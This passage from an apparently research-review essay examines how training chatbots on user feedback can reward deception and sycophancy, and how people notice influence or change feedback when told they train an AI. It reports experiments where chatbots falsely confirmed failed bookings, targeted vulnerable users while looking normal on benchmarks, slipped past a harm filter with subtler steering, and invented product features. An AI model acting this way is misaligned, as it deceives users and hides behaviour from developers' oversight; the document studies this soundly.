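They then corrected one of the three settings, which used general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing.

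Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but one of their own results is evidence against this. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the warning sign they were looking for, rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. The missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but changing the model or the prompts was apparently enough to remove the warning sign, which suggests that the effect is fragile.

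They did not repeat the human evaluation or the programming experiment, although they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions. The measurements of evaluators' mistakes therefore still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but the claim that ordinary training produces such models is now much weaker.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that they limited the information deliberately, because real judges can't check long texts either. This justifies the limits on the reward model better than those on the answering model. An annotator in a hurry may well skip the story, but a developer has no reason to hide it from the model that must answer. In the earlier arithmetic, the reward model is a rater with zero chance of noticing an invented quotation. Training on such a rater is a fair test of what selection does in an extreme case, but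 it is poor evidence of how often real annotators are in that position.

The critics do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll also co-wrote a study in which the model could have told the truth.

### Four groups of simulated users

That study is by Williams and colleagues, whose account of how training can target individual users came up earlier. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot that had already gone through safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations and the simulated users scored them. The researchers treated the best-scoring conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-scoring as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on these labels, and repeated the process with the new version. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization,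 needs only a good or bad label for each example, which suits the feedback that companies get from users.

The conversations came from four settings. In the first, users talked about a problem such as gambling or drinking and gave good feedback when the chatbot supported the habit. In the second, they asked political questions and liked answers that agreed with them. In the third, they asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and if they went ahead, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience that raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this part unrealistic. In the last, users wanted to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event. The booking always failed, and only the chatbot could see the error message.

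Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The chatbot encouraged the habits, endorsed extreme political views, left out the drawbacks of the risky choice, and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

Both overt and covert influence grew, and the difference between the settings matches the theory. A user who wants support for gambling can see the encouragement and likes it, so the penalty is zero and training gives the chatbot no incentive to hide what it is doing. In the booking task, users gave poor feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, but they could not mark down a false confirmation because it looked the same to them as a true one. The objection to the QuALITY experiment doesn't apply here, since the chatbot had the error message and could have reported it.

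The simulated users are programs that produce scores according to instructions, so it makes no sense to ask whether they know they are training a model. The same scores could come from people who enjoy encouragement and know that their feedback trains the model, or from people who have never heard of training, and the trained chatbot would be identical. The experiment varies the feedback but doesn't test how this knowledge would change the feedback real people give.

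### Why a careful majority may not help

Many people would give a chatbot bad feedback for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with a mix of users. Most gave good feedback only to responsible advice, but a small group still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the addiction. It also received a short profile of each user, which suggested that those in the small group were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot and described the others as independent.

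Even when the small group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in that group and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the group shrank.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that encouragement raises approval by 0.3 with a vulnerable user and lowers it by 0.5 with anyone else. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, encouragement changes average approval by 0.02 × 0.3 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.484, so the majority's disapproval protects vulnerable users too. Encouragement would raise average approval only if more than 62.5% of users were vulnerable. If the chatbot can tell users apart, it can encourage only the vulnerable ones, gaining 0.3 in their conversations and losing nothing in the others.

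The exponential formula for the vulnerable users' conversations then no longer depends on the size of the group. With β at 0.05, a reward of 0.3 multiplies the probability of encouragement by exp(6), or about 400, whether vulnerable users make up 2% of the population or half of it. Because the majority never has these conversations, its thumbs-down has no effect on them.

In real training, the same parameters produce the replies to everyone, so what the model learns from the majority could also suppress the behaviour with the small group. The formula can't show whether that happens. In this experiment, any such effect was too weak to protect the 2%.

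The profiles described gullibility almost outright, which made gullible users easier for the chatbot to identify. Williams and colleagues report that the result also holds when the profiles don't indicate gullibility, as long as something distinguishes the two groups. Real users would have to reveal the difference through what they write or through details the chatbot has stored about them. If they do, making most raters more careful would not protect the rest.

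Such targeting is also hard for a developer to detect. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language on their chatbots. Even chatbots trained only on users who rewarded bad behaviour often scored no worse than the original, and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference from it. The tests don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a chatbot's average score can look normal even if it treats a small group of users quite differently.

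### A filter that catches only part of it

One remedy is to check the feedback before using it. Williams and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, whatever the user's score. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, the chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the trip. Much of this steering got past the filter, and a person might easily mistake it for advice.

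This would be expected from any penalty that falls only on what someone notices, because the false confirmation loses its reward while the subtler tactic keeps its own. The penalty came from a program reading the conversation, though, so the result supports the mechanism without showing that telling people their feedback trains an AI would make them stricter. Throwing a conversation out is also milder than marking it down, since the reply then earns neither reward nor punishment. In another version the researchers used the flagged conversations as bad examples, but no version of the filter was clearly the best.

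In the settings with harmful habits and political questions, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. Williams and colleagues conclude that it learned from the borderline cases that got through. The formula does not account for this because it treats each reply separately. In a real model, rewarding mild encouragement also makes strong encouragement more likely, so a filter can fail even if it catches every instance of the worst behaviour.

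Adding safety examples to the training data helped even less. The researchers made these examples as much as three quarters of the data, but the harmful behaviour changed little, while the chatbots did better on the public tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

### Larger models and a later test

Williams and colleagues also trained models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour rose substantially there too, even though the researchers had put less effort into tuning the training, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one small model. The experiments don't show what happens with the far more capable models of 2026. A more capable model can more often earn approval by being right (accuracy rose in the corrected QuALITY experiment), but it may also be better at misleading people without their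 noticing.

A later experiment found the same tendency in a much milder form. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They gave the models a real source for each text, such as a product description, and instructed them to stay truthful. Twenty simulated readers with different personalities chose between two versions of each text, and the models learned from the version most readers preferred. The readers judged the texts without the source, so they had little chance of catching a claim that went beyond it.

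Most measures of harmful content rose, though some of the large proportional increases were from low starting rates. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% of posts to between 4.0% and 4.8%, depending on the training method. Misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4%. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with one method and 5.5% with the other. A language model produced all of these counts, and human checks supported its accuracy.

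El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people. Participants who compared pairs of sales pitches preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the appeal to simulated readers carried over to real ones. Deception can't explain much of that preference, because training had raised the rate of misrepresentation in this model's pitches only from 2.3% to 2.6%, far too little to account for a lead of six percentage points over an even split. Most of what the model learned must have been ordinary salesmanship. If that is typical, raters who became better at noticing false claims would remove some of the harm but leave most of the persuasion in place.

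### Judging after the consequences

If raters can't see what is wrong with a reply when they read it, a developer could ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant in *RLHS*. In their main setting, a user needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the assistant, which has information on the features of three options. The user gets a value of 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature, and at most 1 for buying a suitable product, with less if a cheaper one would have done.

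Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K. An honest assistant says so, the user buys nothing, and the value is 0. A dishonest assistant says the cheapest one has 8K. The user expects a value of 1, gives a good rating, buys the television and ends up with −1. The lie therefore scores 1 higher than honesty if the rating is based on the value the user expects, and 1 lower if it is based on the outcome. The assistant can raise a rating based on expected value by changing what the user expects, but it can't change whether the television has 8K.

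Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones could be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome and show it to the rater before asking for feedback. The simulation may contain mistakes, but it doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so the assistant gains nothing by making false claims to exploit them.

During training, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters played the users and the judges, and the assistants were Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the judge gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the value users obtained fell below zero. The trained assistant claimed, for example, that two televisions had 8K when neither did. The assistants could see the product table, so missing text can't explain this, though it may explain the QuALITY result. When the judge saw the outcome before giving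 feedback, satisfaction and value both rose, and the assistant admitted that no option met the requirement.

Liang and colleagues then tested two finished assistants on 200 people, each of whom used one in a simulated shop. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 right after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

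| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome stage | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value obtained | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to return the product | 64% | 23% |

When they decided, people rated the two assistants almost the same, although one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Their first ratings of that assistant did not correlate significantly with the value they obtained. Immediate feedback alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

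The same 200 people gave both ratings within minutes, and information about the product was enough to lower their ratings from 3.74 to 2.65. Nobody told them anything about training in between, so their rater knowledge did not change. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to improving perception without changing rater knowledge. However, these ratings were used only for evaluation, and the training relied on a simulated judge.

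It also improves perception indirectly. A buyer who learns that the television lacks 8K sees the result of the assistant's influence and may trace it to the false claim. This feedback penalises harm, but not influence that turns out well or has no visible result. It could also penalise honest advice that happened to end badly, though not in a shop where the right choice was always clear from the table.

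The method works best where an outcome can contradict what the user came to believe. With hindsight feedback, the user who quarrelled with her sister might rate the chatbot a month later, when the two are still not speaking. She may regret taking its advice. But if its flattery has convinced her that her sister is the unreasonable one, she may take the silence as further proof and rate the chatbot as highly as she did on the first day.

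## Experiments on whether people notice being influenced

A user who still rates the chatbot highly a month after the quarrel can't tell how much its flattery changed her opinion of her sister. Psychologists were studying such failures long before chatbots existed. Their experiments and the later ones with AI measure three things that are easy to confuse: whether people notice an influence, whether they like its source, and whether it affects them. A high rating for a flattering chatbot shows only that people liked it, whether or not they noticed the flattery.

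### Explaining one's own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. About 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by guessing at plausible causes, much as an onlooker would.

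People can also forget what they used to think. In *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena*, Bem and McConnell (1970) asked students how much control students should have over the curriculum, and a week later had them write an essay against their own view. Writing the essay changed the opinions of students who felt free to refuse. When asked to recall their original ratings, these students remembered ratings that matched their new opinions, so they had no reason to think their opinions had changed.

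In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually justified the choice, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

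All three experiments measured noticing, and the first two also measured being moved. None involved ratings that could train anything.

The main objection to reading these experiments as evidence of a general failure of introspection is that participants often lacked the information they needed to answer the question. Smith and Miller (1978) argued along these lines in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. The effect of position is a difference in what people choose under different arrangements. The researchers could see it by comparing many shoppers, but each shopper saw only one arrangement. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, add that shoppers probably compared the stockings from left to right and, finding no difference, settled on the last pair. If so, a shopper who said she had judged by quality may have described her reasoning correctly.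 The essay experiment tests memory over a week, not whether people notice a change as it happens. And people who suspect that an experimenter has handed them the wrong photograph may be too polite to say so.

This objection defends introspection but doesn't help a rater much, because the user who asks about her sister also sees only one reply and can't know what she would have thought after reading a different one. A developer who tries two versions on thousands of users can see the difference between them.

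### A slant that passes for balance

The experiments with AI described here used people's ratings as research data. None compared people who expected their ratings to train a model with people who did not, so the results cover perception, approval and the penalty, but not whether that expectation makes a difference.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), is an early and much-cited experiment. About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant showed up in the posts and in the opinions people gave afterwards, and participants were often unaware of it. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the assistant ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and only suggested how a sentence might continue.

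*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) compared how much people felt influenced by algorithms with how much they were influenced. In one experiment, participants estimated which way a cloud of dots was moving and saw estimates from different algorithms. An accurate algorithm increased their accuracy about as much as a biased one increased their bias, but they reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. They knew that the algorithms were influencing them, but underestimated the biased one's influence. A rater who penalised influence in proportion to how strongly she felt it would therefore have penalised the accurate algorithm more than the biased one.

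In politics, people seem to mistake a chatbot's agreement for a lack of bias. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed contested issues with chatbots, some of which were instructed to agree with them and others to challenge them. Talking to an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and considered it unbiased, but considered the disagreeable one highly biased. Besides enjoyment and attitude change, the study therefore measured perceived bias, which comes close to measuring whether people noticed the influence. In PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers describe the result as people's "blindness to sycophantic AI".

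Blindness may be too strong a word, since a person who believes her view is correct will naturally regard a chatbot that shares it as fair, even if she has overlooked nothing about its tone. More importantly for training, Rathje and colleagues traced the change in attitudes to one-sided facts and the enjoyment to validation, meaning praise and reassurance, so what people liked was partly separate from what changed their attitudes. Training on enjoyment would directly reward validation, and would make one-sided facts more common mostly where they accompanied it.

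### Advice on real quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is the closest experimental match to the user's quarrel with her sister. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written a post on an internet forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what the writer had done. In the other, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to take one side or the other.

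Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate how much they were in the right, how willing they were to repair the relationship, and what they thought of the adviser. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
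| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varying its stated author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but they were in the same direction. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

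The evidence on whether people notice the influence is less direct than these measures of liking and being moved. Participants wrote down their impressions, and many called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair". In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants described the disapproving chatbot this way about as often. People apparently did not see the approval as a reason to doubt the chatbot's fairness. In the experiment that varied the stated author, participants rated the reply as less trustworthy if they believed an AI had written it, but it moved them just as much.

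The comparison may overstate how attractive sycophancy is in practice. The disapproving version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A frank friend would be gentler, and people may rate kind criticism well above condemnation. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral version because they found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments show that people prefer approval to condemnation, and that which one they receive affects how they see a quarrel. They leave uncertain how much higher a rater would score flattery than tactful honesty, which is the gain that the earlier arithmetic requires.

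### A careful reasoner can miss it too

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that vanity isn't needed to explain why people fail to see a slant in their favour. Its experiment adapted a puzzle from 1960. Participants learned that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a hidden rule, guessed the rule, and then saw further examples. Many guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two", but the rule in this version was that all three numbers are even.

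Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for learning from evidence, each new example multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how many times more likely it is under one than the other. The narrow rule allows fewer sets of numbers than the broad one, so any particular set that fits both is more likely under the narrow rule. Suppose 8, 10, 12 is ten times as likely under the narrow rule. A person who starts with even odds should then favour that rule by 10 to 1, and by 100 to 1 after another such example.

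That reasoning is sound if the examples were drawn from the true rule. But a sycophantic chatbot picks examples because they fit the person's guess. It would show her such examples whichever of the two rules was true, so they aren't evidence for either, and the odds should stay even. She reasons correctly from a false assumption about how the chatbot chose the examples, and examining her own thoughts more carefully wouldn't reveal that the assumption is false.

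Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who played a game with GPT-5.1 in which they tried to find a rule. When the model showed random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of those who gave a final answer found the rule. When it had no special instructions about examples, only 5.9% did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as it did with a chatbot told to be sycophantic. The experiment measured changes in people's beliefs, but not how much they liked the chatbot.

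The covert reply in the quarrel example works the same way. A user who reads only the facts that favour her side may weigh them sensibly. She could discount them only if she knew that the chatbot had left out the rest.

### Where extra flattery earns nothing

Other experiments give less reason for alarm. The broadest, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), had 1,500 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, including investing, giving money away and estimating probabilities. For each task, participants stated which way they were leaning, then chose either without help, after chatting with an ordinary AI model, or after chatting with a version instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers could therefore compare the effects of AI advice with no advice, which Cheng and colleagues could not do in their experiments.

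The ordinary model was sycophantic by several measures. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it, and flattered more than it criticised in all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected such advice to push people further the way they already leaned. Instead, the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely values vary). In tasks with a correct answer, the advice also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

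Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the model mentioning enough considerations people had overlooked to outweigh its slant. The slant still mattered, because the more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but even that version didn't push people further apart than no advice. The results fit a finding they cite from Rathje and colleagues, that standard models had no effect on political attitudes and only deliberately agreeable or disagreeable models sometimes had one.

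Participants also rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less inclined to choose it again for a later decision. Training on those ratings would have selected against it. The ratings don't show why. Participants may have recognised the flattery and disliked it, in which case the penalty applied, or they may have wanted the information that the flattery displaced. The study measured how much participants liked each version and how much it influenced them. The closest it came to measuring whether they noticed the influence was a question about the drawbacks of AI tools, and participants who mentioned flattery in their answers were affected no differently from the others.

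Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that extra flattery brought no benefit, but that removing the usual amount had a drawback. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, ranging from strict accuracy to strong agreement, with the unmodified model in between. On a test in which a simulated user keeps pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified model 59.6% and the most agreeable version 8.7%. The researchers then had 200 people discuss public policy with one of the versions, and 198 others get feedback on emails they had written.

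People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the unmodified model. The versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions or in how good the finished emails were. However, people who talked with the accurate version were more likely than those who talked with the unmodified model to end up less confident. With only about fifty people for each version in each study, modest differences could have gone undetected. Like Conlon and Schwardmann, Naveed and Fain measured how much people liked the AI and whether it influenced them.

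These ratings suggest that approval levels off near the amount of agreement current models already provide. If so, selecting for approval would do little to increase sycophancy but would make it harder to reduce. Earlier training on approval may have produced the present level of sycophancy, so its popularity does not prove it harmless.

Some people notice agreement without recognising it as influence. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a 2025 study of trust in sycophantic chatbots, several participants said that constant agreement made the chatbot less credible. But one participant, whose chatbot had shifted its position towards his, thought this was fine as long as the user had "credible and valid arguments". He noticed the shift, which a more suspicious rater would penalise, but took it as a sign that his reasoning was good. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in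 Conversational AI* (2026) reports similarly mixed reactions to flattery in everyday use.

### Influence that left the ratings unchanged

So far, the influence that moved people has come with something they could like or dislike, such as approval or criticism. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested influence with less to like or dislike. They asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, chat with GPT-5.4, and then rank the companies again. No ranking was correct, and the chatbot argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers had assigned in rotation regardless of what the participant thought.

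For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income, household and values. The evidence about the companies was the same for everyone. This tailoring raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and it roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the chatbot's ranking. In a separate manipulation, matching the chatbot's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

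Rahman and colleagues had people rate the chatbot on seven measures, including the quality of its replies, its likeability, its trustworthiness and whether they would use it again. Tailoring had no detectable effect on any of them. The average likelihood of using it again was 5.38 out of 7 without tailoring and 5.29 with tailoring.

Participants recognised the tailoring, and when asked how much the chatbot had affected their decision, they gave an average of 5.20 out of 7 with tailoring and 4.46 without. Their sense of who was influenced more was also at least roughly right. People with less investing experience felt more influenced than experienced investors, and their rankings tended to move further, though the difference in movement was not statistically reliable. This is one of the few experiments to measure noticing, liking and being moved together, and it found that people noticed the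 influence without rewarding or penalising it.

Participants may have noticed the influence partly because the researchers asked them about it directly, minutes after the chat. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button is rating only whether a reply was good, and may never consider whether it has changed her mind.

Doubting the chatbot's advice also did little to protect participants from its influence. Those whose first ranking was furthest from the chatbot's tended to judge its advice less correct, but they also moved their rankings further towards it. Part of that movement is to be expected, because people who already agreed with the chatbot had no room to move closer, but participants could still rate the advice poorly and follow it.

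In the earlier formula, the gain in approval and the penalty were both close to zero here, so tailored and untailored replies would have earned about the same reward, and training on the ratings would have left their relative frequency roughly unchanged. Going unnoticed lets a tactic keep whatever approval it gains, but doesn't create any. The covert reply in the quarrel example gained 0.2 because it told the user she was right. A chatbot that steers people between equally reasonable investments may not please them any more than one that doesn't, and in that case training on their ratings won't favor steering, however well hidden it is.

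The experiment can't establish that the gain was exactly zero. The reported averages and spreads are compatible with anything from tailoring lowering the quality rating by about 0.4 points to raising it by about 0.3. Training on millions of reactions can pick up much smaller differences. Participants also chose between hypothetical investments after a single short chat, and never found out how the companies performed. Other things can affect ratings over a longer period. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close it seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. If every version of a model produces the same change, that change doesn't lead training to favour one version over another.

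The effect of training also depends on what the developer counts as feedback. In the investment experiment, people who received tailored arguments exchanged slightly fewer messages with the chatbot, an average of 11.6 rather than 12.6. A company that rewarded long conversations would therefore have selected weakly against tailoring. A trading app that earned a fee whenever customers changed their holdings might instead reward those changes. If each revised ranking counted as 1 and each unchanged one as 0, tailored conversations would have scored 0.24 higher on average. With β at 0.05, as in the earlier example, the exponential formula turns that difference into a more than hundredfold advantage for tailoring, even though it did not make customers like the chatbot more.

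## Experiments that tell people they are training an AI

To test whether people give different feedback when they know it will train an AI, researchers have to tell some people about the training, leave others uninformed, and compare their reactions. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) did this with a bargaining game in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. People who knew about the training reacted more harshly to unfair treatment, even though it cost them money. Whether a notice has this effect outside the laboratory seems to depend a good deal on whether people read it.

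### An offer of two dollars

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the proposer offers $2 out of $10 and the responder accepts, she gets $2 and the proposer keeps $8. If she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. Rejecting a low offer costs the responder a little and the proposer a lot, so it works as a punishment.

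Treiman and colleagues recruited people online to play 24 rounds as the responder. Half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted anything below $4 as unfair. They told one randomly chosen group that its responses would train an AI it would face in a later session. In every round, this group saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder. The control group played the same game without being told about any training.

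Participants were paid real money, but not much. After the last round, they received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $2 offer therefore cost them 10 cents, and only if that round was chosen. If every amount appeared equally often, someone who rejected all the unfair offers gave up 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to pay for fairness if more money were at stake.

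Among the 213 people analysed, those who knew about the training rejected more unfair offers, while the two groups accepted fair offers about equally often. The paper shows the acceptance rates only in a plot, but its test statistics imply a gap on unfair offers of roughly a third of a standard deviation.

This supports the assumption in the earlier arithmetic that informed raters impose a heavier penalty. Nothing in the game corresponds to the units of that example, though, so it can't support the fivefold increase assumed there.

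### Training an AI for someone else

Participants may have trained the AI only to earn more from it later. The later session was to pay 15% instead of 5%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would have earned them another 45 cents if that round came up. Treiman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 335 people, adding a group who learned that the AI they trained would face other participants instead of them.

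This group rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as the people who were training an AI for themselves. Each of these two groups differed from the control group by between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, a larger gap than in the first experiment. Both also accepted fewer fair offers, apparently because they were stricter about $4, the least generous offer that counted as fair. The first experiment showed no such difference. If the difference is real, people who know they are training an AI also raise their standards, and a chatbot they train could lose reward for replies that others would have let pass.

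TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes another version in which participants were told that nobody in the study would meet the AI. The results were much the same. This makes it harder to explain the rejections as a favour that participants expected others to return, a possibility Treiman and colleagues had raised.

A later, larger paper by the same researchers, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each. People again rejected more unfair offers when they believed they were training an AI, whether or not they stood to benefit. Because people often behave better when they think someone is looking, one experiment tested whether the webcam icon had caused the effect by making participants feel watched. The researchers removed the icon and the effect remained,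 according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*.

The effect also outlasted the training. When participants returned two or three days later to play again, the researchers told them that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues regard this as a new habit, although the first session took only about five minutes. A person's feedback can therefore stay harsher after the reason for being harsh has gone, so a company that stopped reminding users about training might still receive altered feedback for a while.

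### Why they did it

Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, so the experiment doesn't establish whether people felt responsible for what the AI would become. Kool is cautious about guessing their motives. He thinks the experiment may only have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that they "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The persistence of the effect fits this reading, because participants were no longer training an AI in the later session.

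*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three more experiments on whether the change is intuitive or deliberate. According to a summary on the website of Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, the change is intuitive. That would fit the earlier assumption that knowing they are training an AI makes people harsher without making them more attentive.

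Participants also had to guess what their rejections would teach the AI, because the researchers didn't explain how it would learn. If it learned to maximise its own earnings, rejecting a $2 offer would teach it to offer more. If it learned to minimise the responder's earnings, the same rejection would count as a success, since the responder got nothing. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would behave differently if they knew the AI's goal, and in particular would punish a profit-seeking AI more.

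Knowing that they are training an AI also doesn't guarantee that people will give the feedback a developer would want. Treiman gives the example of people who drive with unusual care because they are training a self-driving car. A car that learned only from them might be dangerous in a city where everyone else speeds through yellow lights. People can also have worse aims. The 2023 paper describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users who knew full well that they were training Tay deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

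### Agreeing without reading

Participants in the 2023 experiments could hardly have missed the news that they were training an AI. The instructions told them, and a reminder then appeared for two seconds at the start of every round. Real services usually leave people free to ignore such information, and Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, brought the ultimatum game closer to that situation. (CDM Lab, Kool's research group, lists the paper as submitted, so it may still change in review.)

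The first of the paper's two experiments varied whether participants could choose to let their responses train an AI, and whether they could read about how the training would affect future participants. Most agreed to the training, and most didn't read the details. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who didn't know about any training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers.

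Treiman and colleagues conclude that information about training changes feedback only when people engage with it. That may be right, but people chose for themselves whether to read the information, so the readers may have differed from the rest to begin with. In an invented example, one person in five reads such notices. These people reject 70% of unfair offers whether or not they are told about training, and everyone else rejects 50%. A group told nothing about training would include both kinds of people and reject 54% overall. In a group given the notice, the readers would still reject 70% and the rest 50%. Comparing each with the uninformed group's 54% would suggest that the notice changed the readers' behavior and barely affected the others, even though it affected no one.

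Self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, because the earlier experiments randomly assigned who was told about the training and the two groups still behaved differently. But those experiments can't show how much of the gap between readers and non-readers in the later study comes from reading. Comparing everyone who was offered the details with everyone who wasn't would avoid self-selection, but it would understate the effect of reading, since most people who were offered the details didn't read them.

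The second experiment tested whether the length of the notice matters. People spent about as long on a detailed notice as on a brief one, and their behaviour changed by a similar amount. They evidently skimmed the longer text or stopped partway. A company that wanted its users to know more would therefore gain little by lengthening a notice of this kind. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave if they read the detailed version in full.

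These studies suggest that agreeing to let one's feedback train an AI is poor evidence of knowing that it does. People can click to consent and then react as if they had never heard of it. But even a small minority who read what they agree to might affect what a model learns. In the earlier calculation, one informed rater in twelve was enough to favour covert influence if the model couldn't tell raters apart.

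### Liking a song one hates

Rejecting an unfair offer expresses both an opinion of that offer and a wish about future ones. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which the two can differ. They built a music player resembling Spotify and recruited 750 people to use it. They analysed 657 of them, excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song.

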